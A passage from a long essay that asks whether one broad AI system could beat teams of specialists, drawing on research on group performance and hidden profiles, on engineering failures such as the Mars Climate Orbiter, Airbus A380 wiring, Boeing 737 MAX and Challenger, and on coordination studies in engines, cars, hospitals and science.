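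*Oops!... I did it again* (2025) reports that the original study concluded that Brooks's law applies to collaborative software development. The data fit Brooks's explanation better than the law itself, because lower output per person doesn't mean that a project finishes later. The estimate also holds constant the number of colleagues whose code each member edited and the share of each member's edits made to other people's code. Without these adjustments, the results imply a smaller fall in output per person, of about 13 to 21 per cent.

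Some of this fall may have nothing to do with coordination. According to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a core team can write up to 90 per cent of an open-source project's code, while many other people contribute only once. A project that attracts more occasional contributors will have lower output per person even if nobody works more slowly. But Gote and colleagues also found lower output in teams whose members more often edited code that someone else had written. This could be because people lose time understanding each other's work, although it could also be because the harder parts of a program need more people to revise them.

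Other researchers have found that output grows faster than team size. The disagreement may come from how researchers chose their projects. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* compares a random sample of 164 projects with the nearly 60 popular projects in a rival study, each of which had more than 50 active developers. A random sample contains few large teams, so Gote and colleagues sampled across the whole range of team sizes. Among the suitable projects they found on GitHub, 95,763 had two to four developers and only 28 had more than 871.

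*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, where output grew faster than team size, though the effect weakened above ten people. Gote and colleagues found a possible best size of 7 people on one of their eight measures and 19 on another, but neither result held after their adjustments. At least in some projects, a second or third colleague may well add more output than is lost to coordination. The evidence for falling output is stronger in large teams, where a single mind would avoid more coordination.

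### Knowledge that stays with one member

A group can talk at length and still fail to use what its members know. *Process loss* is the gap between what a group could achieve with its members' abilities and what it does achieve. Members may put in less effort because others are working too, or follow a confident colleague who is wrong. In a project that combines several fields, the most relevant loss occurs when someone has an important fact and doesn't mention it, or mentions it and is ignored.

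Suppose three engineers must choose between two valves, and every advantage counts equally. Valve A has six advantages and valve B has four. All three engineers know B's four, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each engineer therefore prefers B, four to two. If they pooled their knowledge, they would choose A, six to four. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile* because the best choice becomes clear only when members share what each of them alone knows.

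Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every student had read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student read about only some of that candidate's strengths. The members of each group still had all the information between them, but only 18 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate.

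Chance explains part of the problem. If each of the three engineers has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 66 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer, and in a hidden profile most members start out preferring the wrong one.

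*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies. Groups were about eight times less likely to find the best choice when the information was divided among their members than when every member had all of it. They also discussed much more of the information they had in common than of the facts known to only one member. Groups that discussed more of those facts tended to make better decisions.

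This is some of the best support for the single-mind view, because the comparison changes who has the information but keeps the total the same. But the experimenters arranged the facts so that those everyone shared pointed to the wrong answer, so their results can't show how often this happens on real projects. Specialists also usually know their colleagues have different expertise, so they have more reason to ask questions than students who don't know their information differs.

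### When groups beat their best member

The hidden-profile experiments use tasks designed to make sharing information difficult. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied more generally when groups do better than individuals. They took 102 tasks from published experiments and described each by 24 features, such as whether it has a correct answer and whether people can divide it into parts. Online workers rated nearly all the features. The researchers then chose 20 varied tasks, including typing, solving anagrams and assigning students to rooms, and made easy, medium and hard versions of each.

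The researchers recruited 1,231 people and randomly assigned them to work alone, in groups of three or in groups of six. They compared each group with the same number of people who had each done the same task alone, testing whether the group beat the best of those individuals and whether it beat one picked at random.

Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best individual in only five. Group results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 per cent better, depending on the task, its difficulty and the size of the group. For many of these tasks, a manager who could identify the best person would get better results by letting that person work alone. MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026) attributes about 40 to 43 per cent of the variation in outcomes to the task itself.

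Harder tasks didn't always favour groups. Relative to an average individual, groups did better when the room-assignment problem was more complex, but worse when Whac-a-Mole was. The usual task categories didn't help much in predicting how groups would do, either. Psychologists class both making words from letters and writing advertisements as generating ideas, but groups beat the best individual only at making words.

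Hu and colleagues used the features to build a statistical model from 15 of the tasks and predicted the results for the other five. Each result is a ratio, where 1 means the group matched the best individual. The predictions had a typical error of 0.28, compared with 0.37 for a model based on a standard set of task types, which did no better than predicting the average every time. An error of 0.28 is still large when results range from about 0.3 to 1.6, so the model is a rough guide.

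The most useful feature was whether a task had an answer that people could check. Once one member of a group unscrambles a word, the others can see that it is right and move on. The next most useful was how much creative thinking the task needed, and more of it favoured groups. Groups also did better when members could work on separate parts. They did worse when nobody could be sure whether a solution would work, as with moral dilemmas or advertisements. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that pooling different perspectives is inefficient and can lead to conflict, although people often expect it to make groups best at ambiguous problems.

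The advantage of groups on creative tasks depends on what they are compared with. Earlier studies added up the different ideas of everyone who had worked alone, and found that people produced fewer ideas in a group. Hu and colleagues instead compared a group with one individual at a time. When the task was to think of ways to categorize foods, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. For a group of three, that would be only about half as many ideas per person as the best individual produced. Whether the extra ideas justify the extra people depends on how valuable those ideas are.

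Twenty tasks is also a small number for separating the effects of 24 features, especially when the features tend to occur together. The researchers chose tasks with different features but didn't vary one feature while keeping the rest of a task the same. The model is therefore better evidence of which kinds of task favoured groups than of why they did.

These groups were not teams of specialists. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory tasks are short, self-contained and need little training, whereas organisations need specialised work within long projects. Anyone in the experiment could attempt a whole task alone, so it made sense to compare a group with its best member, but nobody on Europa Clipper could have done the whole job.

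The experiment therefore can't measure what a team gains from expertise that only one member has. It is closer to a choice between one broad AI system and several copies of it, since any copy could attempt the whole job. Copies of a model, however, are much more alike than people are. Even then, the better choice for a spacecraft project would vary from one decision to the next. Engineers can test whether a heater reaches the right temperature, but they can't check in the same way whether five extra flybys are worth the additional radiation.

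## Engineering disasters at the boundaries between specialties

Accident investigations often establish what each group of specialists knew and when, so they can show what happens when specialists misunderstand each other on a spacecraft or airliner project. Laboratory tasks are too small to show this. Engineers often cite three cases as failures at the boundaries between specialties: the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, the wiring problems that delayed the Airbus A380 in 2006, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

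The same four questions help to explain each of these disasters: whether anyone knew the critical fact, whether they knew that it mattered to another group, whether they passed it on, and whether someone with more authority overruled them. A single mind that held every field could see why one group's fact mattered to another and would not need to pass it on. It would have no such advantage where the people in charge had heard about the danger and went ahead anyway.

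### A spacecraft and a file in the wrong units

The Mars Climate Orbiter was a weather satellite that would also relay signals from a lander due to arrive ten weeks later. Lockheed Martin built the orbiter and operated it from Denver, while JPL navigated it from California. The Los Angeles Times article *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the orbiter's cost at $125 million.

Spinning wheels inside the Mars Climate Orbiter kept it pointing the right way. Sunlight pressing on its solar array slowly turned the craft, and the wheels absorbed the turning. Small thrusters fired from time to time so that the wheels could slow down, but each firing also nudged the orbiter slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each nudge and wrote it to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the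 interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated every nudge by a factor of 4.45.

Suppose a thruster firing delivered one pound-second of impulse. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so its speed would change by about 7.1 millimetres a second, but the navigators' software would record only 1.6. Over 100 days, the missing 5.5 millimetres a second would carry the orbiter 47 kilometres from its predicted position, ignoring gravity and later corrections. The size of this firing is invented, but the thrusters did fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected.

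They had expected fewer firings because they assumed the orbiter resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar arrays. The orbiter's array was asymmetrical, so sunlight turned the craft more. Engineers had planned to flip the craft by 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect. They later dropped the flips as unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators how this would affect the trajectory.

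The navigators had several chances to find the error. For the first four months, they couldn't use the files because of formatting faults, so they estimated the nudges themselves from emails saying when the thrusters had fired. Within a week of receiving usable files in April 1999, they could see that the figures seemed too low. They had trouble measuring the discrepancy because they tracked the orbiter by its Doppler shift, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the push was sideways. The orbiter also calculated its own changes in velocity, in the correct units, and transmitted them to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

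The navigators planned their last course correction, on 15 September, so that the orbiter would pass 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the following week, their estimate of that altitude fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it fell to 110. Engineers thought 80 kilometres was the lowest altitude the orbiter could survive. The investigators later calculated that it had come within 57 kilometres of the surface.

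One more manoeuvre could have raised it. The team discussed this shortly before arrival but had never prepared or tested the procedure. The commands already running on board also left no time for it, and a different orbit might have made the orbiter late for its work with the lander. Neither the navigators nor the spacecraft's operators fully understood how badly they needed the manoeuvre.

NASA found that five months of doubts had not led to a fix partly because the navigators had raised them informally by email. The formal reporting system, which some people on the project did not understand the purpose of, would have tracked the problem until someone resolved it. The navigators did not explain their concern effectively, and the spacecraft's operators did not understand it. The navigators also had little time, because only one of them and a team leader handled the orbiter while their organisation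 ran three missions. In its second report (NASA, 2000), the board added that the Mars programme had accepted significant cuts in money and staff, and that the inexperience of the team that wrote the faulty program was a key factor in the loss.

The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories* puts more of the blame on managers. It claims they would not respond until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". If so, the failure had as much to do with authority as with communication. But the article's account calls for some caution, because it gives the error as a factor of about three, while the investigators found 4.45.

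The strongest evidence that a conversation would have been enough comes from the week after the loss. The navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft's engineers on 27 September, and two days later the teams knew about the error in the units. People look harder for a mistake after losing a spacecraft, but the same discussion in April would have given the teams five months to find it.

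### Wiring that did not fit

The A380's problems killed nobody, so no accident board investigated them, and most of the public evidence comes from executives and journalists. Airbus had the nose sections built in France, the fuselages in Germany, the wings in Britain and the tails in Spain, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006). Workers in Toulouse then joined the sections.

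The sites coordinated their work through a shared three-dimensional computer model. But Shelley reports in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* that the German and Spanish offices used version 4 of a design program called Catia, while the French and British offices used version 5. Engineers in Hamburg couldn't add their wiring changes to the shared model in France. If a designer at one site moves a bracket by just ten centimetres and the model at the other site doesn't change, a bundle of cables can arrive too short to reach its connector.

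When the A380 fuselage sections from Hamburg reached Toulouse, the wiring didn't match. Airbus's chief executive, Christian Streiff, said that installing it took nearly six months per aircraft instead of the expected two (Los Angeles Times, *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*). Engineers could not make some of the wiring changes prompted by flight tests (Los Angeles Times, *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall*). Airbus had also offered to customise the interiors to win orders, which Time (2006) calls a huge complication for a manufacturer.

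The A380 fell two years behind schedule. At the time, FlightGlobal's *Airbus reveals latest A380 delay will cost EADS €2.8 billion* gave the pre-tax earnings that Airbus's parent company was expected to lose between 2006 and 2010. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* later put the lost profits at about €5 billion. The figures don't necessarily conflict, since the first covers only the latest of several delays.

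Airbus already knew about the difference in software. The Seattle Times reports that an earlier chief executive, Noël Forgeard, had tried to get engineers in every country to use a single design system. Managers also knew that wiring design had become a bottleneck, but they underestimated it. In June 2006 they expected a delay of about six months, but a full analysis then revealed much worse problems. Tom Williams, the executive in charge of Airbus's programmes, admitted that the company's earlier remedies "were not sufficient", according to AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006).

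It is less clear why Hamburg kept the older software. *Not many people get a chance to make a $2 Billion mistake* (2006), a blog post, quotes an unidentified press article in which unnamed people claim that many Hamburg engineers wanted to switch but lacked support from headquarters. Changing would have taken time and money, and the old system may have protected jobs because it needed more labour. This is weak evidence, but it fits DW's *Overruns Force Re-Think*, which reports that Airbus managers had split production between countries to keep all the partners happy.

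### A flight control function that kept growing

In 2011, Boeing needed a quick response to a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's A320. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, which regulators first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The size and position of the engines made the new model, the 737 MAX, less stable in certain conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

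Dominic Gates and Mike Baker of the Seattle Times described in 2019 how Boeing had expanded this function. Boeing first intended it for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It would act only if one sensor measured a high *angle of attack* (the nose too high relative to the oncoming air) and another measured unusually strong acceleration. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where strong acceleration is unlikely, and so removed the acceleration condition. Because control surfaces have less effect at low speed, Boeing also let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now trigger this much larger movement repeatedly.

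The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of who knew what. Democratic staff wrote it, and they blame both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the regulations. The staff accept that it may have, and take this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

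Some people at Boeing knew a great deal about the risks of MCAS. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015, engineers questioned the system's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and in 2016 they asked what would happen if the readings were false and whether pilots could counter repeated activations. The people who raised concerns included an *authorised representative*, a Boeing employee who checks designs on the FAA's behalf. Colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly enough.

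No rule required Boeing to report the simulator result or the engineers' concerns to the FAA, and it did not. Gates reported that the safety analysis Boeing submitted still gave the function's limit as 0.6 degrees, and that some FAA engineers learned of the higher figure only after the first crash. Anyone who relied on that analysis would have assessed a less powerful system than the one Boeing installed.

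Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer for the aircraft, had an integrator's job. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that he approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers had approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

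These gaps were partly deliberate. As early as 2013, Boeing tried to keep MCAS from being defined as a new function, because that would have meant higher costs, more certification work and more pilot training. It also kept delivering aircraft after learning that the light meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes.

The first crash also followed a failed handoff between two crews. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted, faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times without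 knowing that the switches had worked, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

### When the engineers spoke up

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger was a different kind of failure. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was far below that. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to hold back the hot gas.

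NASA managers on the conference call challenged the advice. Morton Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. A seal failed the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

Even in this case, knowledge didn't reach everyone who needed it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior NASA officials who gave final approval had never heard about the engineers' objection. It also faulted the people on the call for looking for a pattern only among flights with damaged seals. One of those flights had taken place in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission included the flights without damage, it concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F (18°C). Someone who knew more about statistics might have made a stronger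 case that evening.

But the managers on the call already knew what the engineers feared and why, because experts in the right field had told them directly. A broad AI system that only gave advice would have been in the same position as the engineers. If it had made the decision itself, the outcome would have depended on how much risk it would accept to keep to the schedule.

### What one mind could have prevented

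| | Did anyone know the critical fact? | Did anyone know it mattered to another group? | Did they pass it on? | Did someone overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Only in part: navigators saw that the figures looked wrong, but not why | Not clearly | Informally | Disputed |
| Airbus A380 | Yes, the sites used different software | Yes, but managers misjudged the effect | Yes, at least to senior managers | Possibly, for reasons of cost, time and national interest |
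| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, among some engineers and test pilots | Yes | Within Boeing, but not to the FAA or airline pilots | Yes, colleagues dismissed some concerns |
| Challenger | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not to the most senior officials | Yes |

One mind that understood both the design and the navigation of the Mars Climate Orbiter would probably have saved it. It would have expected the lopsided solar array to cause more thruster firings and known that the orbiter was transmitting a second set of figures, so it would have had little reason to tolerate a discrepancy for five months.

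However, every engineer in Denver and California knew the difference between a pound and a newton. The teams lacked a fact about one file, not general knowledge. Two copies of one language model could make the same mistake if one had read only the file and the other only the program.

Supporters of careful division can also cite this case, because the engineers had agreed on the right interface and written it down but did not enforce it. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) attributes the loss to a testing process that failed to confirm that the software met its requirements. A test that followed one known thruster firing from the spacecraft's data through to the navigators' software could have revealed the error without anyone needing to master both fields. In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, JPL director Edward Stone likewise emphasised the failure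 "to recognize and correct this simple error".

A single system that designed the whole A380 in one model would have avoided the mismatch between Hamburg and Toulouse. But Airbus could also have avoided it by giving both sites the same version of the program, as Forgeard had apparently wanted. Its managers knew this was needed, though perhaps not how urgently. Broader knowledge might have helped them estimate the cost of waiting, but it would not have changed the partners' wish to keep work in their own countries.

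The 737 MAX is harder to judge. A chief engineer who knew the whole system could have put three facts together: one bad sensor could activate MCAS, MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. Together, these facts were strong grounds to demand a second sensor. A broad system in Teal's position would probably have recognised the danger. Whether that would have prevented the crashes depends on how Boeing would have responded to the warning, and the company had commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor change.

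Regulators can overrule experts too. In February 2019, specialists at the FAA rejected Boeing's decision to remove copper foil that helped protect the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers reversed the ruling a week later. By then, Boeing had left the foil off about 40 sets of wings, and one FAA official believed the company was counting on the agency's reluctance to make it scrap them. An AI system that understood lightning, carbon fibre and fuel tanks might have agreed with the specialists, but the managers could have overruled it just as easily.

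### The trouble with learning from disasters

We can't tell from these four cases how often specialists fail to understand each other, since people study them because they went wrong. If a colleague notices a wrong unit in time, there is usually no formal investigation. NASA (2000) states that most mission failures and serious errors come from a breakdown in communication or a failure to follow existing procedures. Even if that is true, many successful missions may have had the same breakdowns. The organisation that lost the Mars Climate Orbiter was using the same stretched staff to operate Mars Global Surveyor, which was working in orbit around Mars. A fair estimate would need records of ordinary projects, including those that went well.

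The choice of cases also favours the single-mind view. A list of failures between specialties leaves out cases where one trusted expert made a mistake that nobody else checked, such as the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907.

Investigators' methods shape their conclusions as well. NASA's rules defined a root cause as the first act or omission in the chain of events that "could have been controlled systematically" by a policy, a procedure or a person following one. Under that definition, the root cause of the orbiter's loss was the failure to use metric units. Budget cuts could not be the root cause if they came before anything the board considered controllable in this way, although they may have contributed as much to the loss. The board also listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication and inadequate staffing and training, but had no way to measure how much each contributed.

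Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Once investigators know that the units were wrong, the navigators' doubts stand out from their other worries that summer. The same board also had to anticipate problems with the orbiter's companion, Mars Polar Lander, which was still on its way to Mars. The board's experts listed eight concerns specific to the lander, including frozen fuel lines and uneven thrust. The lander disappeared on arrival in December 1999. A later review concluded that the most likely cause was a false signal from sensors in its legs, which led the software to shut down the engines too early. Their list did not include this fault, which was also at an interface, between the legs and the software.

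## How often boundaries between experts fail in ordinary work

Ordinary projects show better than disasters how often specialists fail to coordinate. To measure this, researchers need to know where one group's work affected another's and whether the two groups talked. They have done this for an aircraft engine and several car models. Studies of hospitals and university research help to show how much of the loss from poor coordination people can prevent, and whether it comes from differences in knowledge or from distance.

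### Missed conversations on an aircraft engine

Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles studied Pratt & Whitney's PW4098, a large airliner engine, in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (2004). The engine had 54 main components in eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine. Each component had its own design team, and the company grouped the teams by system, so its organisation mirrored the engine's structure.

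The researchers first asked experts on the engine which components depended on which others. A component might need another to leave it space, bear a load, or supply material, energy or information. The experts rated how critical each of these five kinds of dependency was, from −2 to +2. The researchers added up the ratings, ignoring minus signs, and called an interface strong if the total was more than four. They counted each direction separately, because one component can affect another without being affected in return. They found 569 interfaces, 250 of them strong.

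They then asked key members of the teams how often they had requested technical information from each of the other teams, and how critical that information was. If vibration from the turbine's vanes could damage its blades, for example, the blade team should have consulted the vane team. For 220 of the 569 interfaces, or 39 per cent, the team whose component depended on the other reported no significant direct communication.

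| Interfaces | Number | Share with no direct communication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 569 | 39% |
| Within one system | 231 | 19% |
| Between systems | 338 | 52% |
| Between systems, strong | 115 | 46% |
| Between systems, weak | 223 | 55% |
| Between two compact systems | 110 | 64% |
| Between systems, at least one spread through the engine | 228 | 46% |

The best predictor was whether the interface crossed from one group of teams to another. Among interfaces that did, importance made surprisingly little difference, and the gap between 46 and 55 per cent could be due to chance. In later interviews, engineers confirmed that they had mistaken many strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones, and so had not planned for them.

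Groups designing compact systems, whose outside links are mostly with a few neighbours, communicated with each other least. Engineers working on systems spread through the whole engine, such as its controls, seem to have been more used to consulting other groups. Modular design may therefore leave fewer interfaces between groups but make people more likely to neglect those that remain. The difference between the two kinds of system is less certain than the other results, because it narrowly lost statistical significance when Sosa and colleagues allowed for indirect links between components.

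Their statistical model also complicates the comparison between 19 and 52 per cent. Interfaces and conversations both cluster within groups. Given the strength of that clustering, the teams matched conversations to interfaces across boundaries better than the model would predict. The engineers were fairly good at choosing whom to contact in other groups, but they still missed about half of the interfaces with those groups.

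### How many of the missed conversations mattered

The 39 per cent is not a failure rate, because some teams had little to discuss. The PW4098 was based on an earlier engine, and many of the physical fits between its parts were not supposed to change. Other teams learned what they needed through a third team, usually in their own group. The researchers also left Pratt & Whitney's six integration teams out of the comparison. These teams, whose job was to make sure the engine worked as a whole, dealt with almost every component team.

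Missing a weak interface typically made a part slightly less efficient or durable, which can still be expensive in an engine that stays in service for 25 to 30 years. Missing a strong one could be much worse. Two of the programme's major setbacks arose because teams in different compact systems had overlooked a strong interface between them. In one case, excessive loads badly damaged parts in early tests, and the company had to redesign them and rebuild its test engines. In the other, excessive loads shortened the life of a critical component, but nobody found out until the first engines had entered service, and the problem cost substantially more to fix.

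The table implies that about 53 strong interfaces between systems had no direct communication. If two of them led to major setbacks, the rate was about one in 26. Most missed conversations did little harm, but the engineers couldn't tell beforehand which two would cause the setbacks.

Written requirements did not solve the problem. Pratt & Whitney had its teams regularly update a document of each component's requirements, partly to encourage them to talk to each other. In two cases, teams followed the document and saw no need to meet. A meeting would have revealed loads passing between their components that the document didn't mention. These loads caused problems later.

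Some teams did find interfaces that the experts had not listed. Of the 423 cases in which one component team consulted another, 74 matched no interface on the experts' list. A low-pressure turbine team, for example, realised that a test of the fan would send high loads through the engine, and arranged to meet one of the fan teams. Sosa and colleagues regard such conversations as almost always useful. After the study, Pratt & Whitney set up two teams for the next engine, one for the loads from a broken fan blade and one for the burner's effects on parts downstream.

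A new design can add many such links. *Interplay between product architecture and organizational structure* estimates that a new architecture for one large engineered system would require 55 more interactions between teams, an increase of 25 per cent, and 38 more within them.

Pratt & Whitney's teams were cross-functional, so each already combined several kinds of expertise. The boundaries they failed to cross separated parts of the engine more than fields of knowledge. A turbine engineer understands what a load is, but may not know that a particular fan test will produce one. A single AI agent that kept track of the whole engine could have avoided gaps between components as well as gaps between fields. Fifty-four copies of one model, each working on its own component, would still have had to share information about the test.

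### Coordination and car repairs

Pratt & Whitney's two setbacks are too few to show how strongly poor coordination affects quality. In *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) looked for that relationship statistically in a major car maker's warranty repairs.

The researchers could not rely on a survey because they needed cars that had been on sale for at least a year. Design work on those cars had begun as much as five years earlier, and many of the engineers had since changed jobs. According to Reliable Plant, a trade publication, the company also refused to let the researchers map emails and phone calls, which it considered too intrusive. They used engineering change orders instead. An engineer files one whenever a part is released or its design changes, and the order identifies the other parts and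 engineers affected.

The researchers used these records to build two networks. The first showed how closely the car's subsystems, such as the front suspension and the steering wheel, depended on each other. The second showed how much the engineers responsible for those subsystems coordinated. A subsystem had a *coordination deficit* if its connections in the first network exceeded those in the second.

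Subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty repairs in the 2005 model year, and again when the researchers repeated the analysis for 2006. Repairs were most common for subsystems with a moderate number of connections. According to Hopp, everyone expects the most complex subsystems to be difficult and pays attention to them, while the simplest need little coordination, so those in between are easy to overlook.

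Managers in the industry attribute 40 per cent of quality problems to design rather than manufacturing. Hopp told Reliable Plant that "roughly 20 percent of those design problems can be traced to inadequate communication", which would be about 8 per cent of all quality problems.

Hopp's figure is somewhat high but not unreasonable, based on a rough check against the published statistics for 2006. A one-unit increase in the deficit was associated with 2.44 more warranty incidents, and the average deficit was 0.115. Multiplying the two gives 0.28 incidents, compared with an average of 4.54 per subsystem. On this estimate, removing every deficit would prevent about 6 per cent of incidents, or about 15 per cent of design problems if 40 per cent of incidents come from design.

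Both figures depend on the assumption that the deficits caused the repairs. Subsystems with many connections also tended to have larger deficits (a correlation of 0.52), and the model that produced the 2.44 did not separately control for the number of connections. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from highly connected subsystems being harder to design. But the model adjusts for repairs in an earlier model year, which would hide part of the damage if engineers failed to coordinate on the same subsystem year after year.

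Warranty repairs also cover only the faults that reached customers, not what the company spent on meetings, delays and correcting errors before the cars went on sale. A system that never lost information between engineers might prevent only a small share of repairs but save much more during development.

### What better handoffs can achieve

If better procedures can prevent most of these losses, a single mind has less of an advantage over a team. Hospitals are a good place to test this, because doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift.

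In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues published a study of I-PASS, a programme for improving these handoffs, in the New England Journal of Medicine. The first four letters stand for what a doctor should tell the next one: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, what needs doing, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The final letter stands for synthesis, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. The programme also included training and feedback from senior doctors who observed handoffs.

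The researchers compared error rates before and after nine hospitals introduced the programme for doctors training in paediatrics. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100. Errors that harmed a patient fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs took about as long as before, at roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The study did not compare these hospitals with others that lacked the programme, so something else might have reduced errors over the same period. But harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients were healthier or the researchers less thorough. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, so the programme did not work equally well everywhere.

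If I-PASS caused the whole improvement, poor handoffs had contributed to at least 23 per cent of the errors. The share could be higher, since the improved handoffs were probably still imperfect. Many of the remaining errors, such as wrong diagnoses, may have had nothing to do with handoffs.

These doctors lost facts about particular patients. They were all training in the same specialty, so the cause was rarely that one didn't understand the other's field. A fixed list of what to pass on might help AI agents too, but engineering handoffs are harder to standardise because a new project may depend on a fact that nobody thought to list.

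### Different fields or different places

Specialists who misunderstand each other's fields often work in different buildings, companies or countries as well, and distance causes difficulties of its own.

*In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011), a follow-up study at the same car maker, looked at distance within a single company. It covered four vehicle programmes that produced eleven new models for 2006. When engineers at more sites shared the design of a subsystem, they were less likely to finish on time and made more errors. The effect on errors was stronger for subsystems with many connections to the rest of the car. The paper also cites an earlier study of software work, which found that tasks divided between sites took about two and a half times as long as similar tasks at one site.

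The company may have divided the harder jobs among more sites because it needed experts from each, in which case some of the delays would have happened anyway. Hopp suggested moving just a few key people, so that a highly connected subsystem was divided among three sites instead of four, or two instead of three.

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler separated the two kinds of distance more directly in a 2005 paper on 62 research collaborations that the US National Science Foundation had funded in 1998 and 1999. Projects with lead researchers at more universities coordinated less well and reported fewer successes, such as new findings and tools. Projects that combined more disciplines reported as many successes as those that combined fewer. They later studied 491 collaborations and again found that projects spread over more universities did less to coordinate and achieved less. The weaker coordination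 explained part of the difference in results.

This suggests that working in separate institutions hindered projects more than coming from separate fields. However, the researchers judged their own success, and those who applied for these grants had chosen partners they expected to work well with. Specialists assigned to an engineering project might understand each other less easily. The projects with more disciplines reported as many successes as those with fewer, but they might have achieved more if their members had needed less explanation from each other.

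Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko found that scientists whose work was more interdisciplinary published fewer papers, but other researchers cited those papers more often. Their 2017 study covered almost 900 scientists at university research centres and their 32,000 articles. They measured how far each scientist's work ranged across disciplines, giving more weight to combinations of dissimilar disciplines.

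The lower output could come from the effort of learning another field, from difficulties in working with its specialists, or from journal reviewers who are slower to accept work that doesn't fit their subject. A system that already knew both fields would avoid the first problem and much of the second, but its papers would face the same reviewers. The additional citations suggest that connections between distant fields are often worth making, so a system that made them more easily could be valuable even if it saved little on ordinary projects.

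## Chief engineers and other people who integrate a whole project

Some organisations already ask one person, such as a chief engineer, software architect or laboratory director, to understand a whole project. Their projects are the nearest existing test of whether a project does better when one mind decides its trade-offs, though these people know fewer fields than the AI system Patel imagines. Many of the projects went well, but it is harder to tell whether this was because these people knew so much, because others had to listen to them, or because they had good teams.

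### Brooks's case for a single designer

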